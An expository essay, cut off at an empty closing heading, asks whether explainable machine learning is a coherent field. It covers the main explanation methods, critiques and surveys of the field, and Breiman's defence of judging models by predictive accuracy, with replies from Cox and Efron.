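# Is explainable machine learning a coherent field, and is explainability a property of a model alone?

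## Models, explanations and the three questions in dispute

Explainable machine learning, usually shortened to XAI, is research on making the outputs or the workings of learned models understandable to people. The name also covers much work labelled interpretability. The research is needed because developers can inspect every parameter of a modern model and still be unable to follow how an input leads to an output. Such a model is called a black box, even when its code and parameters are public. Some researchers respond by building models that people can read directly. Others keep the black box and, after training, run a second procedure that produces an account of the model's behaviour, called a post-hoc explanation. Both groups write of "explaining the model", but they often mean different things by it.

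### What a model learns and what it leaves out

A supervised model is a function f that takes a list of facts about a case, the features x, and returns a prediction f(x) of some outcome y. A learning algorithm chooses f by searching a large family of functions for one whose predictions are close to the known outcomes of many past cases. To estimate how well f predicts new cases, developers hold back part of the data and measure the average error on it. This test error is the usual measure of predictive accuracy.

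A medical example shows how much a model's test score can miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, uses the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11 percent of whom died. Each record holds 46 features, including age, asthma, blood pressure, laboratory values and chest X-ray findings. The aim is to predict each patient's probability of death, so that doctors can admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. The researchers trained several kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the remaining 4,352. They scored each model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a randomly picked patient who died than to one who survived (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The scores were respectable and close together, ranging from 0.843 to 0.858.

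In the 1990s an earlier project trained a rule-learning system on pneumonia data, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the records was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana and colleagues' best model learned the same pattern.

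So f can predict the recorded outcomes well and still be badly wrong about asthma. In the data-generating process, the real-world mechanism that produced the data, asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospital practice more than offsets the added danger. f captures only the net result. The test error cannot expose the problem because the test patients received the same kind of care. The problem would cause harm only once a hospital used f to decide who goes home. Asthmatic patients would then receive less aggressive treatment, and the model's predictions would stop holding, as Lipton (2016) observed of this case in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He traces the general demand for interpretability to such gaps between performance on a test set and the consequences of mistakes in use.

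The project's leaders saw the danger and rejected their most accurate models because of it. On one dataset, a neural network had reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler weighted sum. They could have patched the network's treatment of asthma, but they could not find out which other patterns of the same kind it had learned. Caruana and colleagues suggest, for example, that if pregnant women also received extra care, the network might have learned to send them home.

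### What the methods give the user

Caruana and colleagues proposed an additive model that is inherently interpretable, meaning that people can read its decision logic directly. Each feature has a graph that turns its value into a risk score, and ten heat maps do the same for pairs of features. The model adds the scores and converts the sum into a probability. The age graph, for instance, runs from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those 85 and over. The asthma graph wrongly gives patients with asthma a lower risk score, and an expert who notices this can set the graph to zero or redraw it.

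Post-hoc methods explain the model f without changing it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of the case by removing pieces of it, runs f on each copy, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a short linear formula to the results. It looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates f in the neighbourhood π of the case and Ω measures how complicated g is. The user gets a few features with weights. In the paper's example of a flu diagnosis, sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The paper also applies LIME to a text classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one prediction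 gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, another feature attribution method, which scores each feature's contribution to one output. The feature scores and the model's average prediction must add up to that output: f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₘ, where φ₀ is the average prediction and φ₁ to φₘ are the scores of the m features. Suppose the average predicted risk of death is 11 percent and one patient's is 6 percent. SHAP divides the difference of −5 percentage points among her 46 features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors.

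The classic tool for images is the saliency map. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed how steeply the score of a class changes when each pixel changes slightly, and drew the sizes of these slopes as a picture. A radiologist who applied this method to a network that reads chest X-rays would see bright areas where small changes move the score most, but she would not learn what the network computes from those areas.

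A counterfactual explanation describes a change, ideally the smallest possible, that would have altered the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant doesn't need to know how the model works internally, and the bank doesn't need to know what causes people to repay, because the statement is only about the model's score. An equally correct counterfactual for the pneumonia model is that a patient's predicted risk would have been lower if she had had asthma.

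Mechanistic interpretability researchers look inside the network for features and circuits. Features here are patterns of internal activity that stand for something recognisable, and circuits are groups of components that carry out a computation together. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a circuit that a language model uses to identify the indirect object of a clause. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work that establishes what causes what within the model by intervening on its internals, for example by switching a component off or replacing its activity. They say that LIME, SHAP and saliency maps identify which inputs matter but don't describe the computation between input and output.

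### One request, several questions

Take a patient of seventy with asthma, to whom the pneumonia model assigns a low risk. Her doctor says, "Explain this."

She may want to know why f gave this output. She can see at once from the additive model that the asthma term pulled the sum down and the other terms did not outweigh it. LIME or SHAP could give a similar explanation for a black box. If she is instead deciding whether to use the model at all, she needs to know how f works across all its terms and all kinds of patient. An explanation of one case is a poor guide to that because, as Ribeiro and colleagues warn, features that matter near one case may not matter across the model as a whole, and vice versa.

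She may also be asking the medical question of why patients like this one survive more often. Intensive care is the reason. None of the 46 features records it, so a method that uses only f and its inputs cannot identify it. People who knew how the hospitals treated asthma had to supply this explanation.

The same distinction applies in lending. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) distinguish why the system denied an applicant credit from why she is not creditworthy, and they report that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble keeping the two apart. Lipton gives an example in which they differ. A borrower can improve her debt ratio, one of the inputs to a credit score, by asking for higher credit limits and spending no more than before. A correct explanation of the scoring model would support advising her to do this, but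 it would not change her ability to repay.

Examining the network's internals does not close this gap, because a model may rely on computations quite unlike the process that produced its training data. Hu and colleagues therefore treat a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about the world that needs evidence from outside the model.

### How the methods came together and what divides their makers

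Demands for explanation predate today's black-box models. MYCIN, a rule-based program of the 1970s that helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs, had a question answerer that let physicians inspect its advice and reasoning, as *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) recounts. In the 1980s Ryszard Michalski applied the demand to machine learning. His comprehensibility postulate, quoted in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), required learned results to resemble the descriptions a human expert might produce and to be readable in natural language. Work on understanding neural networks was under way in the 1990s. The label XAI spread with a four-year programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and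 Aha) lists the programme's three strategies: deep networks that learn more explainable features, models with an interpretable structure, and simple approximations inferred from any black box. Publications multiplied from about that year, and research has since shifted towards the internal workings of networks. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. It found that 31 percent were on human-recognisable concepts in models, 19 percent on mechanistic interpretability, and 18 percent on feature attribution and saliency maps, with some overlap.

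If explainable machine learning is a single field, a result about saliency maps should have some bearing on a result about circuits or rule lists, which requires the researchers to have a problem in common. A shared name and a shared funder are not enough to establish this. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 77 percent of the papers proposed a new method, while 11 percent formally defined what the explanation should achieve. These figures are rough, because only 25 of the language model's answers were checked, and 88 percent of those matched the researchers' own. The vocabulary is also unsettled. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count both readable models and post-hoc techniques as XAI, whereas Moshkovitz and colleagues reserve the term for post-hoc methods. Lipton had already argued in 2016 that "interpretability" names several distinct ideas.

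A second dispute is over what makes an explanation good. One standard is fidelity to the model, or how accurately the explanation describes what f computes. Another is fidelity to the data-generating process. Some researchers put human understanding first, and others doubt that a model which predicts well needs an explanation at all. An explanation can meet some of these standards and fail others. The statement "asthma lowered this patient's risk score" describes f correctly, comes from the most accurate model in the comparison, and is easy to understand. But it is false as a claim about how asthma affects people with pneumonia, and a doctor who read it that way could send home a patient who then dies.

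One question in dispute is whether researchers, if they agreed on a standard, could state it without mentioning context, meaning the question asked, the person asking, what she already knows and what she will do with the answer. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues think they could not, and include the audience in their definition of explainability. Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that explainability is not a property of the model alone, since an explanation has value only if its recipients can understand it and act on it. On the other side, Lundberg and Lee proved that, once one chooses how to represent a missing feature, exactly one set of additive scores satisfies three mathematical conditions, none of which refers to a user.

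Counterfactual explanations partly support both positions. Moshkovitz and colleagues praise them for their precise objective, which is to find the smallest change that alters the prediction. But "smallest" requires a measure of distance between applicants, and Wachter and colleagues let the choice of measure depend on the particular case, including what the person can change. A defender of a context-free standard can reply that context only selects the task, and that everything after that choice is objective. The opposing view makes a stronger claim, that a model is explainable only together with its assumptions, data and context of use. A criterion that could sort good explanations from bad ones for every purpose, given only f and a proposed explanation, would refute that claim.

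## The case that explainable machine learning is not one field

A criterion for good explanations is worth looking for only if researchers mean roughly the same thing by "explanation", and Lipton doubted that they did. In 2016 he noticed that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the term. He thought either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about which models are interpretable had a "quasi-scientific character". After reading the literature, he concluded that the second was true.

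### One word, many aims

His main evidence was that researchers wanted many different things from interpretability. He listed five aims: trust in the model, knowledge of causes, reliable performance under new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fair decisions. These aims require different things. If trust means confidence that the model predicts well, a high enough test score is enough and interpretation adds nothing. A doctor may get useful information from a diagnosis model that points her to similar past patients, even though she learns nothing about how the model works. But someone who wants to contest a decision needs reasons she can check and a way to overturn the decision if those reasons are false.

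Some of the aims conflict. Lipton warns that a developer who simplifies a model to win doctors' trust may give up accuracy that would have helped patients. Tuning explanations until people like them may produce ones that are plausible but misleading, much as admissions officers have cited "leadership" or "originality" to hide racial discrimination.

Lipton's dilemma leaves out the possibility, though, that a loose word can cover several notions that are each precise enough to study. This is close to his own conclusion. He advises researchers to fix a definition before claiming that a model meets it, which would be pointless if no definition were available. So his argument counts more against using the word without qualification than against the research it describes. Lipton is harsher in a later magazine version, where he writes that the separate ideas "must be disentangled before any progress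 can be made".

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further. She argues that "interpretability" and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical property, such as using few features, captures interpretability. She also argues that people who ask for interpretability usually want something else, such as a decision that is justified or free of discrimination, and can often get it by other means. If they treat interpretability itself as the goal, they stop looking for those other means.

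The example of discrimination supports her argument. A bank worried about it can compare its model's approvals and errors across groups of applicants without explaining any individual prediction. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, defend research on explanations but agree with her about discrimination. They point out that measures of fairness already exist, and that an auditor who relies on explanations instead can be misled, because a model may be unfair even when the protected feature gets an attribution of zero.

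The pneumonia project is a harder case for Krishnan's advice, because its leaders feared patterns that nobody had thought to test for. Her advice works when users can name and measure what they care about, but a readable model is most useful when they can't yet do so. This limits her argument without refuting it, since she claims only that many of the problems can be solved without interpretability.

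A third attack came from inside the field, in Freiesleben and König's *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023). They say they are increasingly frustrated by the conferences they attend, and they call XAI "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn for a discipline that has not settled its basic assumptions, vocabulary and tests. They list eight misconceptions, and the one they consider most important is that an explanation method needs no purpose. They object to papers in which researchers criticize black boxes, present some mathematics and attractive images, and then beat other methods on a benchmark they invented themselves. Four more misconceptions are about evaluation: that methods can be benchmarked without known right answers, that people should get explanations they find intuitive, that every paper needs a study with human participants, and that a method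 is wrong if someone can trick it. The other three are that one best technique exists, that neural networks learn human concepts by accident, and that developers can safely probe a model on inputs unlike any in its training data.

The counterfactual explanation is Freiesleben and König's best example against the idea of one best technique. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan had she been ten years younger. This is useless if she wants to know what to change before applying again, but it may be exactly what she needs if she suspects age discrimination. The model and the statement are the same in both cases, so they can't determine by themselves whether the explanation is good. Freiesleben and König still write of "our field" throughout, and want researchers to repair it by starting from a purpose and choosing a test that fits it.

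### What two surveys found

Moshkovitz and colleagues tried to measure the field's disorder by surveying 617 papers. They searched abstracts from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, discard papers on other subjects and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about the rest. Only 11 percent of the papers included user studies, and the same share included formal definitions, while 56 percent tested whether the explanation matched the model. About a fifth emphasised theory, but mostly on matters peripheral to explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers build methods before deciding what the methods should achieve, which makes their results hard to compare or build on.

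The survey's figures are less certain than they look. The language model recorded only what each paper claimed, and the researchers checked just 25 of its thousands of answers, which is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 69 to 97 percent. With roughly one check per question, this does little to support the 11 percent figures in particular. The sample also extends beyond XAI as Moshkovitz and colleagues define it. Half of the papers claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, which they do not count as XAI, and only a quarter were mainly about post-hoc explanation. The survey leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. However, a smaller check of two conferences on computer vision and language processing found similar results, with user studies in about 19 percent of papers and formal definitions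 in 4 percent or fewer.

The 11 percent figure counts only papers in which the language model found a formal definition of interpretability or explainability itself. Researchers who look for the smallest change that reverses a loan decision have a precise problem even if they never define either term. We would expect a low figure if explainability were in disarray, but also if it were a collection of well-defined smaller problems. The user-study figure is ambiguous too, because Freiesleben and König deny that every paper needs such a study. They think researchers can settle what counts as an explanation by conceptual analysis, and need participants only to find out which explanations work for whom.

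The second survey asked people who had used explanation methods about a recent project. Moshkovitz and colleagues set aside nine of the 43 respondents who had used only inherently interpretable models. Twenty-four of the remaining 34 worked in universities and six in industry, so the results apply more to researchers than to companies. Feature attribution was the most popular choice, but its 24 users named 16 techniques. Eighteen of the 34 said they had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had not checked whether theirs were correct.

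Most respondents were still satisfied. Fifteen said the methods had helped them significantly, eleven said moderately, and only one said they had not helped at all. Of the fifteen who could not judge an explanation's quality, at least seven must therefore have found explanations helpful. This is possible, because even a wrong explanation can send a developer back to look at her data. But Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that practitioners in earlier research were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. So while the answers are decent evidence that people find uses for these methods, they are poor evidence that the explanations are right.

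### Explanations as statistics

Bordt and colleagues think much of the trouble comes from the word "explanation", which leads people to expect from an algorithm what they would get from a person explaining herself. They propose a more modest comparison. A statistic reduces something large to a few numbers, as the mean reduces a whole distribution of incomes to one. A post-hoc explanation does the same to a learned function. They define a statistic of a function as a rule F that takes a function f, a probability distribution D over inputs and a particular case x, and returns a list of k numbers:

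F(f, D, x) ∈ ℝᵏ

SHAP, LIME, the slopes behind a saliency map and the nearest case that gets a different label all fit this form. Even under this minimal definition, an explanation can depend on the distribution D as well as the model. SHAP uses D to average over features treated as unknown, so the same patient can get different SHAP scores for the same model when the comparison population changes.

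The definition is easy to satisfy, since even a rule that returns the number 7 for every model is a statistic of a function. Bordt and colleagues accept this and add a separate requirement that a statistic have an interpretation, meaning that it formalises an intuitive concept and its relation to that concept is clear. Counterfactual explanations meet this requirement because they show what would need to change to get a different prediction, and it is clear that they do so for one case only. The p-value also meets it, because it is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Scientists still often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and Bordt and colleagues expect worse confusion over numbers that have no agreed meaning.

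No one can strictly prove that a formula captures an informal idea, but Bordt and colleagues describe two kinds of argument that come close to proof. One is convergence. In the 1930s, several logicians tried to define exactly the intuitive notion of what can be computed by following rules. Turing's machines, Church's lambda calculus and the general recursive functions looked nothing alike, yet they turned out to describe exactly the same class of functions. That agreement is a strong reason to think the logicians had captured the notion they started with.

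Feature attribution shows the opposite pattern, which Bordt and colleagues call divergence. Researchers offer LIME, SHAP and many other methods for identifying which features were important for a prediction. These methods often give conflicting scores for the same prediction, so they can't all be formalising the same concept.

Their other kind of argument is derivation, in which they list the properties that any formalisation must have and then prove that only one candidate has them. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof for SHAP is an example. It establishes what feature importance is only if we already accept that it must satisfy their conditions.

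Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The mean and median of a set of incomes also differ, but nobody thinks one of them must be wrong, because people know what each is for. Bordt and colleagues remark that it would be absurd to run a benchmark to find out which of the two interprets distributions better. The conflict between attribution methods is a problem as long as researchers present them as rival answers to one vague question. Much of it would disappear if researchers stated clearly which question each method answers.

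Defining explanations as statistics of functions preserves explainability as a subject in roughly the sense that applied statistics is one. Its practitioners share a form of reasoning and a duty to say what their numbers mean, but they have no common answer to look for. Bordt and colleagues extend the comparison to mechanistic interpretability, where researchers search for a statistic that reveals something about a particular network instead of applying one fixed statistic to every model. However, the definition leaves the boundary of the subject very blurred. Test error and measures of fairness are also statistics of functions, so the definition does not separate explaining a model from measuring it in any other way.

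### Splitting the field, or leaving it

In *Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) propose dividing the area by what people want from it. They name its two cultures after the defending and attacking teams in computer security. BLUE XAI is for patients, bank customers and other users who want to know whether to accept a decision, and its priorities are simplicity, trust and legal rights. RED XAI is for developers and researchers who want to find faults in a model or learn something from it, and its priority is fidelity to the model and the data. Given a model that predicts the risk of dying from Covid-19, a BLUE researcher would help a patient understand her score, while a RED researcher would look for errors in the model and for clues about a disease that doctors knew little about. Biecek and Samek argue that RED research has suffered because reviewers judge it by BLUE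 standards, for example by demanding studies with lay users for tools that only developers will see.

They chose two cultures rather than five or ten because two are easy to remember. They admit that some uses fit neither, and suggest "purple" for methods such as SHAP that serve both audiences. The split is therefore a practical device, and real projects can fall on both sides of it. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 20 of the 34 respondents wanted to increase trust and 18 wanted to debug or improve a model, so at least four wanted both. Still, the distinction explains a good deal of the disagreement over evaluation. A dense technical plot that baffles a patient may suit the engineer who built the model, and researchers who pool the two audiences will keep arguing about whether it is a good explanation.

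Some researchers want to drop the label "explainable AI". In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (February 2026) call for a "paradigm shift" away from post-hoc explanations meant to earn users' trust, a position with nearly fifty signatories. They trace the failures of XAI to nine root causes: two paradoxes, two confusions and five false assumptions. One confusion is between levels of explanation (a system's algorithm, its apparent psychology and its behaviour), and the other is between correlation and causation. The assumptions they reject include the beliefs that people need to understand an algorithm to trust it, that AI systems reason as people do, and that explanations teach users when to rely on a system.

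The first paradox is that an explanation detailed enough to be accurate will overwhelm most users, while one simple enough to follow will leave out or distort what the model does. The second paradox is presented as a logical one. Suppose a simpler model, M₂, explains a black box, M₁. If M₂ is complete and faithful, then M₁ was already understandable and the explanation is superfluous. If M₂ is incomplete or unfaithful, users need a third model, M₃, to explain how M₂ relates to M₁, then a fourth, without end.

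Neither half of this second argument is convincing. If someone found a simple model that reproduced a black box completely, that would be a success for XAI, whether or not we still called the original a black box. An incomplete explanation also doesn't always need another explanation to support it. The statement that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan leaves out nearly everything about the model, but we can check it by running the model once. Freiesleben and König make the general point that a simple explanation of a complicated model isn't wrong just because it omits some aspects. The first paradox is more serious, but it is a claim about what people can take in, and settling it requires experiments.

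Afroogh and colleagues propose replacing XAI with four lines of work. Experts would verify and certify a system's outputs, much as clinical trials established that paracetamol is safe and effective although nobody fully understands how it works. Philosophers and scientists would work out when an AI system's output counts as knowledge. Designers would build systems for particular groups of users. Developers would keep analysing the internals and behaviour of models under the name "model-centered interpretability", still using tools such as LIME and SHAP. This last line of work closely resembles RED XAI. Their criticism of XAI also exempts inherently interpretable models. Much of what is now called XAI would therefore continue, but without the promise to make lay users trust black boxes.

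### Whether a field needs a definition

The history of science does not support the sceptical argument's premise that people must agree on a definition to share a field. Early in the twentieth century, geneticists disagreed about what a gene was, and some doubted that it was a physical thing. They still made progress, because they could predict the proportions of traits among offspring and check their predictions by counting. In deep learning, a closer example, researchers found network designs and training methods that worked long before they had a theory of why, and the theory is still unfinished.

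Moshkovitz and colleagues reject the comparison with deep learning. They argue that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions got measurably better on benchmarks that everyone accepted, and they see no such signal in XAI. This is a better argument than the one from definitions, and it shifts the dispute to whether anything could measure progress in XAI the way test error measures it in prediction.

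Biecek and Samek hope that contests can, and cite two famous ones. In the CASP competition, research groups predict the shapes of proteins, and the organisers compare the predictions with structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Entrants for the Netflix prize predicted film ratings that the company had held back. Both contests had right answers that the entrants couldn't see. Their example from XAI is a 2018 challenge set by the credit-scoring company FICO, which they concede had no simple measure for the explanations themselves.

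Explanations are very hard to evaluate without a known right answer. Suppose a radiologist outlines the tumour on an X-ray and a saliency map highlights some other area. As Biecek and Samek point out, the map may be wrong, or it may accurately show that the model relies on the wrong part of the image. The developer can't tell which from the map's low score against the radiologist's outline.

Some tests avoid this problem. If a developer replaces a network's learned parameters with random ones and the saliency map hardly changes, the map can't have been describing what the network learned. Afroogh and colleagues report that certain gradient-based methods fail this test. The same test makes sense for any explanation that is supposed to depend on what a model has learned, so researchers who use quite different methods can share it as a standard. It can rule out a method but can't rank those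 that pass. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that tests of fidelity measure different things, so a method may pass one and fail another.

Theoretical guarantees have not filled the gap so far. In a blog post on a 2023 talk by von Luxburg, Jessica, a researcher sceptical of XAI, writes that the methods provably work in simple settings where hardly anyone needs an explanation, and that the guarantees available for large networks are of little use. She compares this with clustering, the sorting of data into groups without labels. Theorists got guarantees there by assuming groups so distinct that anyone could see them in the data, but clustering remained a standard tool. An area can evidently be useful for a long time without a general theory of what its results mean, though its users then have to judge each result by what they want it for.

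Freiesleben and König in effect propose making that judgement systematic. A debugging tool would be judged by whether developers find more faults with it. For a method that estimates some property of the data-generating process, researchers can simulate data in which they know the property and check how close the estimate comes. Researchers who share a purpose could then measure progress, compete and build on one another's results, but they would have no single scale for comparing a tool that finds bugs with one that advises loan applicants. Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, looks for the missing unity in causal models. Without something of that kind, explainable machine learning is a field in the way that medicine is one, with many separate tests of success and no general measure of how well its methods explain.

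## The case for judging models by predictive accuracy

Error on held-out cases is a measure of success that nearly everyone in machine learning accepts. Some researchers would also use it to settle the question of explanation. They think predicting well is what justifies trusting a model and, if we can learn anything about the world from it, what makes that possible. The statistician Leo Breiman gave the best-known defence of this view. He had left academia for thirteen years to work as a consultant on problems such as forecasting the next day's ozone levels in Los Angeles.

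### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictures nature as a box. Facts x go in at one side, outcomes y come out at the other, and statisticians want to predict y and to learn how x and y are related. He thought about 98 percent of them belonged to a "data modeling" culture. They assume a form for the inside of the box, such as

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₘxₘ + noise,

then estimate the coefficients b from the data and draw conclusions about nature from them. The other 2 percent, along with many people in computer science, treated the inside of the box as unknown. They looked for any function f(x) that predicts y and judged it by its error on cases it had not seen.

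Breiman objected to the majority's approach because conclusions drawn from a fitted equation are about the equation. They hold for nature only if the equation resembles it, and the usual checks often missed when it did not. He once simulated data with seven inputs and a controlled amount of nonlinearity, and the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. He also recalled a study of university salaries that fitted a linear equation with gender and 25 other variables. The gender coefficient was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination without asking whether a linear equation suited the data. Testing predictions on held-out data is a more direct check because it compares the model's outputs with nature's.

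The models that did best on this check were hard to read. A decision tree sorts cases into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, which almost anyone can follow. When Breiman showed Colorado judges a tree about delays in criminal trials, they could see at once which district was slow. A random forest combines the votes of many such trees, each grown on a random resample of the data and limited to a random selection of variables at each question. Breiman compared single trees with forests on ten datasets, and the forest made fewer errors on every one. On a letter-recognition dataset, the tree got 12.4 percent of 5,000 test cases wrong and the forest 3.4 percent. On a diabetes dataset, the error rates were closer, at 25.3 percent for the tree and 24.2 percent for the forest. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an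 A+ for prediction.

Researchers disagree about whether simplicity generally reduces accuracy this much, but Breiman thought it did and was untroubled. "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information," he wrote. A readable model is one way to learn how x and y are related. Another is to experiment on the most accurate model available, even if it is unreadable. Like Krishnan, he treats interpretability as a means that people have mistaken for the end. But he didn't oppose explanation methods, and researchers would now call the procedure he used to get information out of his forests a post-hoc explanation.

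### The hepatitis patients

Breiman's main medical example uses the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each patient. Someone who predicted survival for every patient would be wrong 20.6 percent of the time. Breiman fitted a logistic regression and a random forest 100 times, each time testing them on a random tenth of the patients held back from the fitting. On average, the regression was wrong 17.4 percent of the time and the forest 12.3 percent.

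He then looked for the variables that mattered most in each model. For the regression, he followed common practice and compared each coefficient with its standard error, which picked out variables 7 and 11. A regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9 percent of the time, a higher error rate than predicting that every patient would live. For the forest, he shuffled the values of one variable at a time among held-out patients and recorded how much the error rose. Variables 12 and 17 stood out. A forest using either one alone had an error of 14.3 percent, and using both brought no improvement because they are highly correlated and carry much the same information.

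Breiman concluded that the more accurate model had also given the more reliable account of the data. His numbers support that here, though a difference of eight patients in one small dataset is weak evidence for a general rule. However, logistic regression, the simpler model, also did quite well once the forest had found the right variable. Its error using variable 12 alone was 15.7 percent, lower than its error using all 19 variables.

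Bradley Efron, another statistician, had already studied the data on these patients. In 1983 he and Persi Diaconis drew 500 resamples of the data and selected the important variables afresh in each. None of the four variables that an earlier analyst had chosen appeared in more than 60 percent of the resamples, and they warned readers not to take the choice too seriously. Breiman thought this was because variables 12 and 17 stand in for each other, so whenever one gets into a model it tends to keep the other out. In a comment printed with Breiman's paper, Efron replied that one or the other of the pair had appeared in 60 percent of the resamples, while variable 19 had appeared in 59 percent by itself, and he asked in what sense any of them were important.

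Breiman admitted that variable importance had puzzled him for years and had no satisfactory theoretical definition. He counted a variable as important if removing it seriously damaged prediction, but when two variables can stand in for each other, removing one does little damage. Bruce Hoadley, who worked at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, saw a deeper difficulty. He expected that if a variable was important in one black box, someone could use other inputs to build an equally accurate black box without it. Breiman called the existence of many different models with about the same accuracy the Rashomon effect. If Hoadley is right, the shuffling test measures how much a particular forest relies on variable 12, and we need a further argument to conclude anything about hepatitis from that.

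### What Cox and Efron objected to

Breiman had criticised medical journals for treating David Cox's model of survival times as a default. Cox wanted to begin with a scientific question rather than the data. He accepted that a black box may be best for some narrow forecasts, such as real-time flood warnings. But people often need predictions for conditions quite unlike those in their data. Cox's examples were the future course of the variant CJD (human mad cow disease) epidemic and the effect on cancer rates of cutting the medical use of X-rays by a tenth. A held-out sample cannot test such predictions, because it comes from the old conditions too. Cox thought forecasters in this position need some understanding of the underlying process.

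Efron's comment was friendlier but no less sceptical. "Prediction by itself is only occasionally sufficient," he wrote. The post office is happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but the doctor who collected the hepatitis data also wanted to understand the disease. Efron also distrusted contests between methods, because researchers can easily cheat without meaning to, by choosing examples that favour the new method or working less hard on the old one.

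In his rejoinder, Breiman agreed with Cox about the epidemic and the X-rays. He thought it reasonable to build a model from the available data and knowledge of the subject when data are scarce and a decision cannot wait, but he rejected the idea that every analysis should start that way. He told Efron that we should have little faith in the causes a model identifies if it barely beats predicting that everyone survives, and that our faith should grow with its accuracy. He added that science has always moved towards more complicated models, and that physicists do not go back to Newton's equations to understand the cosmos just because general relativity is harder to interpret.

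The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks. General relativity is difficult, but physicists can use it to derive what should happen in situations nobody has yet observed, which is what Cox was asking for. A random forest doesn't allow such derivations, so its user has no particular reason to expect good predictions when the inputs fall outside the range of the training data.

Breiman also told a story about a computer scientist who picked stocks with large neural networks for a money management firm. When Breiman asked how he explained the networks to clients, he said he fitted small decision trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed the clients the trees. "Keeps them happy!" he said. Breiman concluded that interpretability is a secondary matter that one can finesse. The story also illustrates what critics now fear from post-hoc explanation, since the clients would have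 been just as happy with trees that misdescribed the networks.

### Accuracy as a sign of the mechanism

People in this debate tend to conflate two claims. One is that accuracy is the best sign that a model has captured the mechanism behind the data. The other is that accuracy is enough, so nobody needs an explanation. Someone can believe either claim without the other. Breiman argued mainly for the first claim, and he advised aiming for accuracy before trying to understand why the model works.

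It is hard to deny his point that a model's coefficients tell us very little if it predicts no better than a blanket guess. But it doesn't follow that better prediction always brings better knowledge of the mechanism. *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* (Efron, 2019) gives a small example in which one method estimates the truth much less accurately than another but predicts almost as well. If we use a sample to estimate the centre of a bell-shaped distribution, the expected squared error of the sample median is 57 percent larger than that of the sample average. If we use the same two numbers to predict the next observation, the median's error is only 2 percent larger, because most of the error comes from the random scatter of the new observation, which is the same for both.

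In his other example, a forest working from measurements of gene activity made only one error in 50 test cases, which Efron called promising for diagnosis but less so for scientific understanding. A forest can combine many weak clues without anyone knowing which are real. In a simplified model with N₀ irrelevant genes, Efron finds that prediction is possible when the number of relevant genes is on the order of √N₀, but identifying them requires a number on the order of N₀. With 10,000 irrelevant genes, about a hundred relevant ones could be enough to diagnose patients but far too few for researchers to identify which genes are relevant. In the 2020 article of the same title, Efron calls the prediction algorithms a powerful addition to statistics that needs substantial further development before scientists can use it routinely.

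### Accuracy in place of explanation

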